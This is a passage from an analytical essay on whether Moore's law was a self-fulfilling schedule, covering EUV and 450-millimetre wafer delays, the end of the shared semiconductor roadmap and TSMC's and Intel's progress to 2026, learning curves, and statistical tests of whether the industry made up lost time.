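where the dose is the light energy that each square centimetre of the coating needs and the power is the light that actually reaches the wafer. If the light is half as bright, each exposure takes twice as long. A factory needs a machine that can expose about 125 wafers an hour, and the Dutch company ASML did not have an EUV machine that could do so until 2017, according to SPIE (2017), the society for optical engineering.

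EUV still had problems even at that speed. Jones (2018), who builds cost models of chip factories, reported that the coatings for the coming 5-nanometre process needed a light dose of about 70 millijoules per square centimetre, when under 50 would have been reasonable. He also expected the process to use EUV for 11 layers, so a machine that exposes 125 wafers an hour could do all the EUV work for only about 11 finished wafers an hour. Jones forecast no production wafers using EUV in 2018 and 900,000 in 2019.

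ASML had also been publishing its own targets. SemiWiki reported that at one conference the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC showed a chart of about a decade of ASML's plans for the power of its light source, and ASML had promised a huge increase in each one. ASML's customers had built their plans around this machine, but their expectations and strong demand were not enough to produce the light on time.

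Money and persistence eventually solved the problem. Intel, Samsung and TSMC bought shares in ASML in 2012 and helped pay for its research. This fits the third test, since companies increased their effort when a technology they were counting on fell behind. It also shows that extra effort can do little to keep a technology on schedule when engineers don't yet know how to make it work.

In the meantime, chipmakers kept introducing new nodes by using the older 193-nanometre light and printing the finest layers in several passes, which was slower and more expensive. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, planned to start its 7-nanometre process this way and add EUV later to cut costs, according to IEEE Spectrum's *GlobalFoundries Halts 7-Nanometer Chip Development*. It installed at least one EUV machine but stopped the programme in 2018 because it did not have enough customers.

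Of the missed targets, this one best supports the self-fulfilling account. Chipmakers who expected their rivals to reach the next node on time had to find a substitute for the late machine, and they did. An expectation about the result can hold even when a particular method fails, as long as another method is available, which was not the case for clock speed.

### The 450-millimetre wafer

Chipmakers can also lower costs by using larger wafers. A 450-millimetre wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 300-millimetre one, so a machine that handles it can process more than twice as many chips at once. In 2001 the planners expected the industry to need the larger size in 2013. By 2009 the roadmap's date had moved up to 2012, according to *Understanding the Effects of Larger Wafers* (George, 2009), an MIT thesis on how the change would affect toolmakers.

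The largest chipmakers, Intel, Samsung and TSMC, announced in 2008 that they would work together on the move to 450 mm wafers, which a TSMC executive called a potential way to keep costs reasonable. In the announcement, *Intel, Samsung Electronics, TSMC reach agreement for 450 mm wafer manufacturing transition*, the companies also recognised that they would have to keep reviewing the target date to make sure the whole industry was ready.

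George reports an estimate by an arm of Sematech that each new machine would cost 1.3 times as much and produce 2.3 times as many chips. Even with much more expensive wafers, the total cost of processing each chip would fall by about 32%. Jones's later models gave a smaller saving of 20 to 25%, according to the chip-design software company Cadence.

For toolmakers the same figures looked much worse. If chipmakers wanted the same number of chips as before, they would need 1/2.3 as many machines at 1.3 times the price. The toolmakers' sales would fall to

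1.3 / 2.3 = 0.57,

or 57% of their former level. Chip production would have to grow by 77% just to bring sales back to where they started, and the toolmakers would still have to recover the cost of developing the machines. The largest chipmakers argued that cheaper chips would increase demand enough to make up for this. But it was the toolmakers who would lose money if they were wrong.

Toolmakers had good reason to doubt such assurances. A single large chipmaker had led each earlier change of wafer size, Intel for 150 millimetres and IBM for 200 millimetres (Castellano, 2010). For 300 millimetres, toolmakers agreed to pay to develop the machines and chipmakers agreed to pay to test them. George cites an estimate that development cost $11.6 billion, compared with $1.3 billion for the 200-millimetre generation.

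Much of that money went on doing the work twice. The industry had set a launch date of 1998, but chipmakers postponed their orders during the Asian financial crisis. By the time they were ready to buy, the processes had changed and toolmakers had to redesign their machines. Then the dot-com slump cut orders again. By George's account, toolmakers were only starting to see a return in 2009, well over a decade after they began. Toolmakers that had ignored the 1998 date and started late saved money.

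George describes toolmakers' choice of whether to develop machines for 450-millimetre wafers as a prisoner's dilemma. As a group they would do better if they all refused, but each could win sales from the others by developing the machines alone. The comparison is only partly right, because a new machine also has no buyers until the other machines a factory needs are ready. George recognised this too, and argued that the change would pay only if enough toolmakers took part to supply a full set of machines, but not so many that each got too small a share of a shrunken market.

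Intel, Samsung, TSMC, IBM and GlobalFoundries formed the Global 450 Consortium with New York State to solve this problem by developing and testing the machines with their makers. A consortium presentation by Borst (2013) stressed that the whole industry had to make the change in a "flawless and synchronized" way. Fudzilla's *ASML pulls plug on new generation of computer chips* put the consortium's budget at about $825 million over five years, with a little more than half coming from equipment suppliers. The total was only about 7% of the estimated cost of developing the 300-millimetre machines.

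By then the largest chipmakers wanted trial production lines by 2016 and full-scale factories by 2018. But Design & Reuse's *Is 450mm Dead In The Water?* noted that only a few companies could afford such factories, so each toolmaker would have very few customers. In late 2013 ASML stopped work on its 450-millimetre lithography machines, without which there could be no complete set of tools. According to Silicon Semiconductor's *WWK*, a spokesperson said that the programme was paused rather than dead, and that customers were not asking for it.

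Intel's commitment had also weakened. SemiWiki reported hearing that Intel had moved all its people off the 450mm project because its existing factories were underused and a new one was empty, and that the expected date was now 2023. *No Sign of 450mm on the Horizon* (McGrath, 2017) reported that the consortium wound down at the end of 2016, when its members decided against a second phase. The industry analyst Dan Hutcheson told McGrath that the idea was probably dead for another five to ten years, and that any revival would depend on equipment companies agreeing to it.

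The plan failed over money, and physics does not seem to have been the obstacle. In 2001 the planners doubted whether anyone could grow such large silicon crystals at a reasonable cost, but the consortium later had wafers to work with and machines to test. Weak demand may have been enough to end the plan however the companies had split the bill, since a chipmaker with idle factories has little use for machines that double its output.

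The same three customers helped fund both of ASML's big projects at the time, but ASML paused its work on large wafers and continued with EUV. Chipmakers needed EUV to keep printing finer features without adding more and more passes through the machine. Larger wafers would only have made existing chips cheaper, and the equipment makers that had to build the machines would have received little of the saving.

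### When a common date helps

A shared date can help companies prepare at the same time and spend money they might otherwise hold back, but only if engineers have a workable method and the companies paying for it expect a return. The clock-speed targets showed that publishing a date does not give engineers a method they lack. The industry missed the date for 450-millimetre wafers because the companies that had to invest did not trust it enough. With the two-year cycle, companies expected their rivals to move faster than the published schedule.

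A workable method is easier to recognise in hindsight. In 2010, EUV lithography might have looked as hopeless as a 20 GHz processor, and anyone can explain a success afterwards by saying that a method must have existed. That explanation is more convincing if people had identified the method and someone had agreed to fund it before the target was due.

By 2001 the insulating layer beneath the transistor gate was less than 2 nanometres thick and leaked too much current, so the roadmap's planners called for replacing it by about 2005 with a material that could be thicker and still do the same job. According to Gargini's *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues* (2023), chipmakers put such a material into production in 2007, after governments had funded research and the Belgian centre IMEC had built the prototypes that Sematech declined to make. Gargini chairs the roadmap's successor and naturally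 gives the planners much of the credit, but his account also shows that setting a date would have achieved little if IMEC had declined too.

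## Chipmaking since the shared roadmap ended, 2016–2026

On 8 July 2016 the Semiconductor Industry Association and its partners released the last edition of the international roadmap, according to Lobner's *2015 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) and Moore's Law*. The leading chipmakers have not drawn up a common schedule since. In chip history, the decade that followed comes closest to the fourth test, which is whether the pace changed when coordination lapsed. But the companies may have stopped coordinating because progress was already getting harder, which would make it difficult to attribute a slowdown to the end of coordination.

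### Why the roadmap closed

Singer's *New roadmap, new strategy* reports that the association had already told participants it would not fund any more of the work. Its public statement, quoted by HPCwire, gave a vague reason, "ever-evolving research needs and technology challenges". IEEE Spectrum's *Transistors Will Stop Shrinking in 2021* (2016) gave a plainer one, that fewer companies were taking part.

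Semiconductor Digest observed that the few companies still developing new processes each had a secret roadmap and little reason to compare it with anyone else's. Many of the others had dropped out because of the cost. In The Economist's *Double, double, toil and trouble*, the consultant Handel Jones estimated that an advanced factory cost around $7 billion in 2016 and could cost more than $16 billion by the 5-nanometre generation. A few years later, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel could make logic chips below 10 nanometres commercially, according to Wong and Plummer in *Implications of Technology Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*.

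A smaller industry has less need for a shared roadmap. If eight suppliers each wanted to know every chipmaker's plans, they would have needed 112 separate conversations when Sematech had 14 members, compared with 24 for three chipmakers. The analyst Dan Hutcheson, who called the closure an "earthquake", told IEEE Spectrum that suppliers in the early 1990s had struggled to work out what chipmakers needed.

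The remaining companies also had different interests in how fast to move. Intel was ahead, and a longer cycle would give it more time to earn back the cost of its factories. A shared timetable is useful to companies that would rather move together than move first, but Samsung and TSMC were trying to catch up, and by 2016 they had little to gain by waiting for Intel.

The planners' last targets were loose. According to HPCwire, each new node would ideally cut the area of a circuit by more than half, and a new node would arrive every two to three years. Over a decade, density would grow 32-fold at the faster pace and tenfold at the slower one. A toolmaker could hardly have planned its deliveries around so wide a range. The planners also expected that after 2021 shrinking the transistors in microprocessors would no longer be economical, and that chipmakers would stack them in layers instead.

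### Intel loses its lead

Intel had begun to slow down before the roadmap closed. It had early plans to introduce its 10-nanometre process in 2015. In 2016 MIT Technology Review reported that Intel had moved the date again, from 2016 to late 2017, and had decided to leave more time between later generations. Intel did not ship 10-nanometre processors in quantity until 2019, four years after the original date.

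Intel chose the longer interval, but most of the delay was unintended. By Intel's own figures, its 14-nanometre process fitted 37.5 million transistors into a square millimetre, and the company designed its 10-nanometre process to fit 100.8 million. That is a 2.7-fold increase, whereas a normal node doubles the number. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography was running late, so Intel had to print the finest layers in several passes, and for years too few of the chips worked. American memory makers had failed in much the same way with the 64K chip.

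TSMC reached a similar density in 2018 with its 7-nanometre process, at first using the same older light as Intel. Despite the names, Wong and Plummer treat Intel's 10-nanometre process and its rivals' 7-nanometre ones as roughly equivalent. So it was possible to make that generation of chips with existing machines. TSMC followed with 5 nanometres in 2020, keeping to the roadmap's two-year pace after the roadmap itself had ended.

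The shared roadmap ended for all three companies at the same time, so its end cannot explain why Intel stalled while TSMC carried on. It also cannot explain the delays Intel had announced before then. The loss of the roadmap might still have slowed all three companies later.

Samsung also moved quickly, but this did not give it the lead. In late 2016 it became the first to start 10-nanometre production, and in 2022 the first to sell chips with gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the current's path on every side. The roadmap's planners had expected that design in about 2019, and TSMC did not adopt it until the end of 2025. *Intel 18A vs Samsung SF2 vs TSMC N2*, published by TechInsights in July 2026, put the yields of Samsung's 2-nanometre process at only 50 to 60%.

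### How fast the leading edge moved

Node names no longer correspond to any measurement on the chip. Wong and Plummer describe them as umbrella terms for successive generations. They say manufacturers keep the names mainly for marketing, and that the names can't be compared directly between companies. The planners of the roadmap's successor still use the old physical definition, which their chairman, Gargini, calls the correct one. According to *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung*, from Tom's Hardware, Samsung's 2-nanometre process may be a renamed late version of its 3-nanometre one.

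Transistor density is a better guide, although analysts also disagree on the figures. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared* gives TechInsights' estimate of 313 million transistors per square millimetre for TSMC's 2-nanometre process, while TrendForce's *Rapidus 2HP Reportedly Surpasses Intel 18A Logic Density* (2025) cites 236 million. Designers assemble logic from small ready-made circuits called standard cells, and density estimates depend heavily on which cells an analyst assumes, as All About Industries notes in *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*.

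| Process | Volume production | Million transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| Intel 14 nm | 2014 | 37.5 |
| TSMC 7 nm | 2018 | 90–95 |
| Intel 10 nm | 2019 | 100.8 |
| TSMC 5 nm | 2020 | – |
| TSMC 3 nm | Early 2023 | – |
| Samsung 2 nm (SF2) | Mid-2025 | 231 |
| Intel 18A | November 2025, on development lines | 238 |
| TSMC 2 nm (N2) | December 2025 | 236 or 313 |

The figure for TSMC's 7-nanometre process is for Apple's 2019 A13 phone chip and comes from PhoneArena's *Upcoming iPhones are going to rock. Here's why*. The other figures are for the most tightly packed standard cells. Estimates for the 5- and 3-nanometre processes use various methods, so the table gives only the dates of those processes.

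From the middle of 2014 to December 2025 is about 138 months. With the higher estimate for TSMC's latest process, the doubling time is

138 / log₂(313/37.5) = 138 / 3.06 = 45 months.

With the lower estimate, the doubling time for density is 52 months. Burg and Ausubel found that density doubled every 33 months from about 1973 to 2013, so each doubling has since taken roughly 40 to 60% longer.

Most of the slowdown came after 2018. Density took about 35 months to double in the period up to TSMC's 7-nanometre process, and 52 to 68 months between that process and 2 nanometres. A finished chip is normally less dense than its densest cells, so if PhoneArena's figure describes the whole A13, the real slowdown was sharper than this. TSMC also took longer to move between processes. The step from 7 to 5 nanometres took two years, and each of the next two steps took nearly three.

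Starting from the density of a whole chip would hide all of this. *Looking to the Future*, an article about the last roadmap, gives 15 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres for Nvidia's P100 processor of 2016, or about 25 million per square millimetre. That figure includes the chip's loosely packed areas, while the 313 million covers only the densest cells. Measured from one to the other, density appears to double about every 31 months, slightly faster than the historical rate.

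Recent gains look smaller still when measured across the whole chips that customers buy. According to Taiwan News, TSMC promised a little over 15% more chip density from its 2-nanometre process than from an improved version of its 3-nanometre one. That figure assumes a mixture of circuits, including memory, which has shrunk much less than logic. A chip with the same contents would need about 13% less area (1 − 1/1.15), whereas the last roadmap's planners had hoped for a reduction of more than 50%. For A16, the process due at the end of 2026, TSMC expects at most 10% more density than its improved 2-nanometre process provides. New nodes still arrive fairly regularly, but each one increases density less than earlier nodes did.

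### What took the roadmap's place

IEEE, the engineers' professional body, took over the planning in 2016, with Gargini still in charge, and renamed it the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems. IEEE's *IRDS Roadmap* lists an edition or an update for almost every year up to 2025. The 2020 edition ran to more than 700 pages, according to EDACafe (2020), and covered subjects far from factory schedules, such as quantum computing. In slides on the project, Gargini (2025) suggests that researchers use it to look 10 to 15 years ahead and product developers one to five. He reports 54,101 downloads in 2023.

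Downloads of the roadmap don't show that companies order machines based on it, though, and the makers of the most advanced chips seem to have little part in it. In 2023 the committee that ran the roadmap had members from Europe, Japan and the United States but none from Korea or Taiwan, according to the list in Gargini's editorial. Korea and Taiwan, home to Samsung and TSMC, had been among the five regions that wrote the previous roadmap.

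Suppliers and customers now plan around dates that each chipmaker announces for itself. TSMC will start commercial production of its next full generation, A14, in 2028, according to Focus Taiwan's *Mass production of A14 process slated for 2028* (2026), and two further versions, A13 and A12, are due in 2029. The names refer to ångströms (tenths of a nanometre) but, like the older nanometre names, are not literal measurements. A company's schedule covers less than the industry's did, but it is easier to believe because the company that announces the date also controls the budget. TSMC delivered its 2-nanometre process in the last quarter of 2025, as it had promised.

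TSMC has to commit to each new generation of chipmaking technology long before announcing it. Its chairman, C.C. Wei, said in July 2026 that developing a new generation, building the factories and reaching mass production now takes five to seven years (TechNews, *魏哲家曝先進製程進度*, 2026). Because a new generation arrives about every three years, TSMC must have two or more under way most of the time.

Customers also commit early. AMD, which designs processors but does not manufacture them, named the 2026 products it would build on TSMC's 2-nanometre process, according to Overclock3D's *TSMC starts N2 volume production, starting its 2nm era*. In October 2026 Wei said that more customers were engaged in developing A14 than had been at the same stage of the 2-nanometre process, as Zhang (2026) reports in *台积电法说会*. Customers have reason to start designing chips for 2028 because TSMC has a record of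 being on time, and their designs in turn give TSMC a reason to have the process ready. Intel's "futures catalog" of 1980 worked similarly.

TSMC plans to invest a record $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026. Some of that money is for new factories for its 3-nanometre process, which will by then be more than three years old, because customers want more of those chips than TSMC can make. These factories increase output but don't bring the next node forward, so the record total is weak evidence that keeping to the schedule is taking more effort.

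All three chipmakers depend on ASML, the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. A sole supplier could keep its customers in step without a published roadmap, since it hears all their plans and cannot afford to develop a different machine for each. But the three are choosing different dates to adopt ASML's newest model, High-NA, which is on sale to all of them. High-NA gathers light over a wider angle and so prints finer lines. TSMC intends to start using it in 2030, when Wei expects it to be mature and cheap enough for mass production. When an analyst on the October call suggested that this would leave TSMC behind some of its competitors, Wei answered that adopting the machine later was no disadvantage.

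TSMC's lead may simply allow it to wait. People in its supply chain say the company has become increasingly open about the bargaining power that lead gives it, according to *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026). A leader also has less reason to hurry when no close rival is likely to beat it to the next node. If everyone else plans around TSMC's dates, progress could be very regular but slower than it was when several companies were competing closely.

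### Cause or effect

The order of events gives some support to the view that coordination ended because progress was already slowing. Intel had postponed its 10-nanometre process and lengthened its cycle before the roadmap's last edition appeared. Singer recalled that the roadmap's organisers had also shifted their focus from manufacturing problems to the needs of whole systems the year before that edition. A TechInsights talk summarised by Cadence showed that, for about a decade, transistor gate lengths had been shrinking more slowly than the roadmaps projected.

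The end of the shared roadmap fits a growing gap between Intel's pace and TSMC's better than it fits a general slowdown that led the industry to give up planning. TSMC brought out its 5-nanometre process only two years after its 7-nanometre one.

The roadmap's closure may also have done harm, but only after a delay. If a generation takes five years or more to develop and build, TSMC did much of the work on its 7- and 5-nanometre processes while the roadmap still existed. The 3-nanometre process was probably the first it developed mostly without one, and also the first to take nearly three years to arrive. The timing is suggestive, but Wei's estimate of five years or more describes the work now, and it was probably quicker in 2016. These generations were also harder and more expensive, which would have lengthened the cycle anyway. The roadmap had not controlled the pace even in its prime,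 when its planners twice called for a three-year cycle and companies kept to two. If its absence slowed anything, it was more likely because suppliers were less well prepared than because chipmakers had lost a date they felt bound to meet.

The three companies all say they began making 2-nanometre-class chips within about six months of one another in 2025, although they had no common schedule. This is weak evidence that they can coordinate well enough by watching one another, because each company named its own process and decided what counted as production. TechInsights estimates that TSMC's version is about a third denser than the other two. A company that hears a rival will have "2 nanometres" in 2025 can use the same name for its own process that year.

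The dates show that leading chipmakers could keep up a two-year cycle for at least four years after the shared roadmap ended, and that Intel's troubles started before the roadmap ended. After 2020, the loss of coordination and the growing difficulty of the work would both have lengthened the cycle, so the dates cannot separate their effects. Toolmakers' development plans from about 2014 to 2020 might. The loss of the roadmap would be partly responsible if suppliers put off machines for the 3-nanometre generation because they no longer trusted anybody's dates, but not if the machines were ready and TSMC needed the extra year to make them work.

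## Other explanations for a steady trend

Chips improved quickly for decades before the industry had a shared roadmap, and the leading makers kept to a two-year cycle for about four years after the roadmap ended. Many other products have become cheaper by a roughly constant percentage each year. If ordinary business conditions can produce such trends, Moore's law may not have needed a shared target either.

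### Steady progress without a chip-style roadmap

Solar panels use silicon, as chips do, but for most of their history their makers had no dated plan like the chip industry's. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) found that the price of solar modules had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. It reports that a watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, and $0.82 in 2013. Governments set some price targets for electricity, such as the US Department of Energy's five cents per kilowatt-hour, but an eventual price target does not specify what each supplier should have ready in which year.

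Chips stand out more for the speed of their improvement than for having a long-term trend. Farmer and Lafond gathered records for 66 technologies, and 53 showed a statistically significant fall in cost. They estimate that transistor prices fell by about 39% a year and DRAM prices by about 36%. Hard disks and DNA sequencing fell in price even faster, but no chemical, food, energy source or household product on the list fell in price by more than about 11% a year. Some technologies have not become cheaper. After inflation, the price of coal has moved up and down within a factor of about three for 150 years with no long-term trend, and nuclear electricity has become two or three times more expensive.

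Computers were also getting cheaper before anyone had heard of Moore's law. Tuomi collected studies that adjust computer prices for quality. In one, the cost of renting a mainframe fell by about 21% a year between 1960 and 1965. In another, desktop computer prices fell by about 18% a year from 1976 to 1989, when the law was already well known. The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* discusses a chart by the inventor Ray Kurzweil of how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy from 1900 onward. The number rises through five kinds of machine, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits.

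Kurzweil's chart is good evidence that computing could improve enormously without a forecast to follow, but weaker evidence that it could improve steadily. Farmer and Lafond cite studies which found that improvement in computing accelerated over such long periods, so it didn't follow a single rate. A century-long chart also hides swings lasting a few years, the kind a shared target might have smoothed out.

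The Technium used solar cells to argue that belief cannot explain Moore's law. If belief were enough, solar power should have improved as fast as chips, because investors and customers would have welcomed that too. The essay was wrong that solar prices were not falling exponentially, since they were, but more slowly. The argument still counts against the idea that people can choose any rate of progress, but it does not rule out that a shared target could keep progress steady at a rate the technology allows.

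Hard disks are a less clear comparison because one company seems to have set their pace. According to The Technium, IBM raised the density of its disks by about 25% a year from 1956 to 1991, which was enough to protect its profit margins. New competitors began improving their disks much faster in the 1980s. In 1990 IBM raised its own target to 60% a year, competitors responded, and by the late 1990s density was growing by more than 100% a year, well above that target. IBM's earlier target may have kept progress steady by holding it back, as MacKenzie thought expectations did for supercomputers. Its 1990 target led the whole industry to work harder.

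### Learning curves

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright published a study of how the cost of making aeroplanes fell with experience. He attributed the savings to workers learning the job and having better tools. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) notes that he considered only improvements in making a fixed design. Economists later generalised his finding into the learning curve, in which unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Irwin and Klenow's cost formula for memory chips is one example.

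With x as the total number of units made so far, the general form is

C(x) = C(1) × x^(−w),

where w was about 0.32 for memory chips. Now suppose that cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, so that x = x₀ × e^(gt). Substituting this into the first equation gives

C(t) = C₀ × e^(−wgt).

Cost then falls at the constant rate w × g and plots as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, even if nobody aims for that line. If each doubling of production cuts cost by 20%, cost falls by about 11% a year when production doubles every two years and by 20% a year when it doubles every year.

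Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared this rule with others in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. They used cost and production records for 62 technologies, each covering 10 to 39 years. For each year, they fitted every rule to the data up to then, forecast later costs and measured the errors. Wright's law forecast best, closely followed by a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. A rule based only on the current year's production did worse over short periods, which suggests that experience matters as well as the size of the factory.

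The comparison gave Wright's law a slight advantage, because it forecasts cost from production and so could use later production figures, while Moore's law used only the date. Moore's law did almost as well because production had grown roughly exponentially in nearly every case, which makes the two laws' forecasts similar. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reached a similar result with a different statistical model. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, and when one law was badly wrong, the other usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount.

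Researchers can distinguish Moore's law from Wright's law only when production stops growing at its usual rate. Nagy and colleagues give the example of solar panels, whose production was doubling about every three years while prices fell by 10% a year, or about 26% per doubling. If production began to double every 18 months, Wright's law would predict price falls of about 18% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 10%. Their data had too few such cases to show which law was right. The personal computer boom of the 1990s may have been such a case for chips, and under Wright's law it would have made prices fall faster regardless of the roadmap.

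Wally Rhines, former head of the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics, argues that Moore's law is just a learning curve. Van Gerven (2023) describes his evidence in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*. Rhines plotted the cost of a computing switch against the total number of switches ever made, both on logarithmic scales, and got one straight line from vacuum tubes through single transistors to integrated circuits. He concludes that costs would have fallen in much the same way without Moore's forecast.

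The line on Rhines's chart is weaker evidence of learning from production than it seems, because Moore's law affects both axes. If a company sold the same number of chips every year at the same price while its engineers kept doubling the transistors on each one, every doubling would halve the price of a transistor and double the yearly output of transistors. This would look like a perfect learning curve on the chart, with a 50% saving per doubling, even if the engineers were working to a schedule and had learned nothing from past production.

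Irwin and Klenow found that little experience carried over from one generation of memory chips to the next, which is another problem for Rhines. The learning Wright described explains well why a 64K chip became cheaper after its launch, but not why the 256K chip followed when it did.

If learning from a growing volume of production explains the trend, the forecast need not have made chips improve faster. It also need not have made them improve steadily, as long as production grew steadily. Companies could still have used the forecast for planning, as they might use any trend they had not caused.

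Expectations can also drive a learning curve. Tuomi reports that in the early 1960s Robert Noyce, then at Fairchild, promised to sell chips for much less than they cost to make at the time, because he expected the cost to fall. A low price brings in orders, and filling the orders provides the experience that lowers the cost. His expectation could therefore help bring about the lower cost, and he acted on it before Moore had published any forecast.

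### Does the industry make up lost time?

If companies are steering towards a schedule, they should hurry after a delay. Let y(t) be the number of doublings a chip has reached by generation t, with a new generation due every two years, and let y*(t) be the number it should have reached on the original schedule. A model of steering is

y(t) = y(t−1) + 1 + c × [y*(t−1) − y(t−1)] + e(t).

Each generation adds one doubling, plus a share c of whatever gap has opened up, plus a random surprise e(t), which is negative when something goes wrong. Without the term in brackets, the model becomes a random walk with drift:

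y(t) = y(t−1) + 1 + e(t).

The drift is the regular doubling, and the surprises simply add up.

Suppose a chip should go from one million components to two million in two years, but a problem delays the industry by a year. A year is half a generation, so after two years the chip is half a doubling short, with about 1.4 million components. If companies make up half of any gap in each generation, the next generation brings 1.25 doublings and leaves the industry six months late, and the one after that brings 1.125 and leaves it three months late. In the random walk, every later generation brings exactly one doubling, so the industry stays a year late.

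| Years from start | On schedule | Steering (c = ½) | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 million | 1.4 million | 1.4 million |
| 4 | 4.0 million | 3.4 million | 2.8 million |
| 6 | 8.0 million | 7.3 million | 5.7 million |
| 8 | 16.0 million | 15.3 million | 11.3 million |

Nobody appears to have run this test on component counts or on the dates of new nodes. The closest work is Farmer and Lafond's on prices. They compared a random walk with a fixed trend line around which prices scatter, so that any slip disappears by the following year (c = 1 in the model above). They used the same kind of test as Nagy and colleagues and made more than 6,000 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. The random walk was more accurate on average, especially over short periods. This year's price plus the usual change was therefore the better forecast of next year's price, and a technology that had fallen behind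 its old trend line should not be expected to return to it.

Farmer and Lafond then let part of each year's surprise carry over into the next year, with the amount set by a parameter θ. A technology that slips by one year ends up 1 + θ years behind, so it recovers all the lost time if θ is −1, recovers none if θ is 0, and falls further behind if θ is positive. The value that best fitted all the technologies together was 0.63, while the estimates for transistors and DRAMs alone were 0.19 and 0.14. By the two chip estimates, a technology that slipped by 12 months would end up about 14 months behind rather than catching up.

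This is evidence against strong steering, but weaker steering could have gone undetected. Each chip estimate uses fewer than 40 yearly changes, which gives a margin of error of about ±0.3 by the usual formula. If companies made up half of any delay every two years, as in the table, θ would be only about −0.15 in yearly data, which is close to the edge of that margin for both products. Farmer and Lafond also warn that many of their figures are averages over a year, and averaging alone can raise θ.

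Prices are also a poor substitute for component counts. A shortage can raise the price of memory while engineers are on schedule, and the price falls back when the shortage ends. That return would look like steering even if nobody was following a plan. Repeating the test with node dates would raise a similar problem. If a historian dates one node six months too late, the interval before it looks too long and the interval after it too short, as if the industry had fallen behind and then caught up.

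Companies may also aim for an interval instead of a fixed date. The 2001 roadmap, for example, scheduled the next node three years after one that had arrived early. A company that follows such a plan never tries to make up lost time, so its progress is a random walk even though it has a clear target. A random walk therefore counts against the idea that companies kept returning to Moore's original line, but they could still have kept progress steady by keeping each slip small.

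Farmer and Lafond's figures allow a rough check of this. They measured how much each technology's yearly price change varied around its average, and found that fast-improving technologies usually varied more. They fitted two curves to this pattern, which together give a range of expected variation at each rate of improvement. The variation is a standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, so a value of 0.24 means prices typically ended the year roughly a quarter above or below where the average fall would have put them.

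| Technology | Average yearly fall in price | Actual variation | Expected variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | 0.31–0.40 |
| DRAM | 36% | 0.38 | 0.29–0.36 |
| Hard disks | 44% | 0.32 | 0.34–0.46 |
| Solar modules | 10% | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Transistor prices were steadier than expected for such a fast-moving technology, and solar prices were less steady. This is what we would expect if a shared schedule smooths progress. But DRAM makers had the most exact timetable, and their prices varied slightly more than expected. Gluts and trade disputes could explain that variation even if the technology improved steadily. The comparison shows that a timetable was not enough to make prices steady, but it doesn't settle whether targets made chip progress steadier.

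### More research for the same pace

Moore's law has become much more expensive to keep up. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimates the increase by adding up the research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 makers of chipmaking equipment, then dividing the total by the wages of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 7% a year. The paper assumes that the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years over the same period, a continuous growth rate of about 35% a year. Each researcher therefore contributed about one eighteenth as much to the growth rate in 2014 as in 1971.

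The increase was eightfold under a narrow definition of chip research and 26-fold under a broad one. For Intel alone it was about 350-fold, mainly because Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

Some economists don't find this surprising. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that a doubling today starts from a chip millions of times denser than those of the early 1970s, so it is odd to expect the same number of people to achieve it. By that reasoning, researchers have become far more productive, since 18 times as many researchers now add millions of times as many transistors. But however productivity is measured, a company that wants to keep doubling on schedule has to pay for 18 times the research.

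The rise in research is what you would expect if companies were trying to meet a target. Bloom and colleagues note that people in the industry often treat the doubling as a goal for their research programmes.

But a growing market could have had the same effect. Suppose companies spend a fixed share of their sales on research. If sales grow steadily, so does research, and if ideas get harder to find at a steady rate, the two can balance. Bloom and colleagues describe this with the equation

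growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S,

where A is the number of transistors on a chip, S is the number of researchers, α is a constant, and β measures how quickly progress gets harder. Growth stays constant only if S grows at a constant rate, and then

growth rate of A = (growth rate of S) / β.

Bloom and colleagues put β at about 0.2 for chips, so research growing at 7% a year gives transistor growth of 7/0.2 = 35% a year. If research had grown at only 3.5% a year, transistors would eventually have doubled every four years instead of every two. The equation contains no target. But the calculation is not independent evidence for the equation, because Bloom and colleagues worked out β from the same 7% and 35%.

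Their own explanation for the growth in research is demand. Computers are useful in so many industries that demand for better chips made the research worth paying for, even as it became less productive. If that is right, a growing market could have made progress fast and steady, and the forecast would have mattered only for planning.

The same equation makes steering harder to test for. If chips fall a year behind while research keeps growing, researchers face a slightly easier problem, so progress speeds up a little. At Bloom and colleagues' rates, this would make up about half of the lost year in ten years. An industry could therefore drift back to its old trend without anybody aiming for it, and only a much quicker recovery, within one or two chip generations, would suggest that the industry was aiming for a target.

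Slumps distinguish the explanations better. A company determined to keep to a schedule should go on investing when its sales fall, while one that spends what it earns should cut back. In the slump of the mid-1980s, Intel had a leading-edge one-megabit DRAM and a leading-edge process to make it, but Moore estimated that competing would cost $400 million in new factories. Tuomi quotes him as saying that nobody was making money from memory and that the decision not to invest was "very easy." Other companies made the one-megabit chip, so the generation still arrived, but at Intel the lack of profit outweighed the schedule.

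Bloom and colleagues assumed a constant rate of progress instead of measuring it each year. Their data therefore don't record any delays that companies might have responded to, and cannot show whether the rest of the industry behaved like this.

### Did demand drive the industry?

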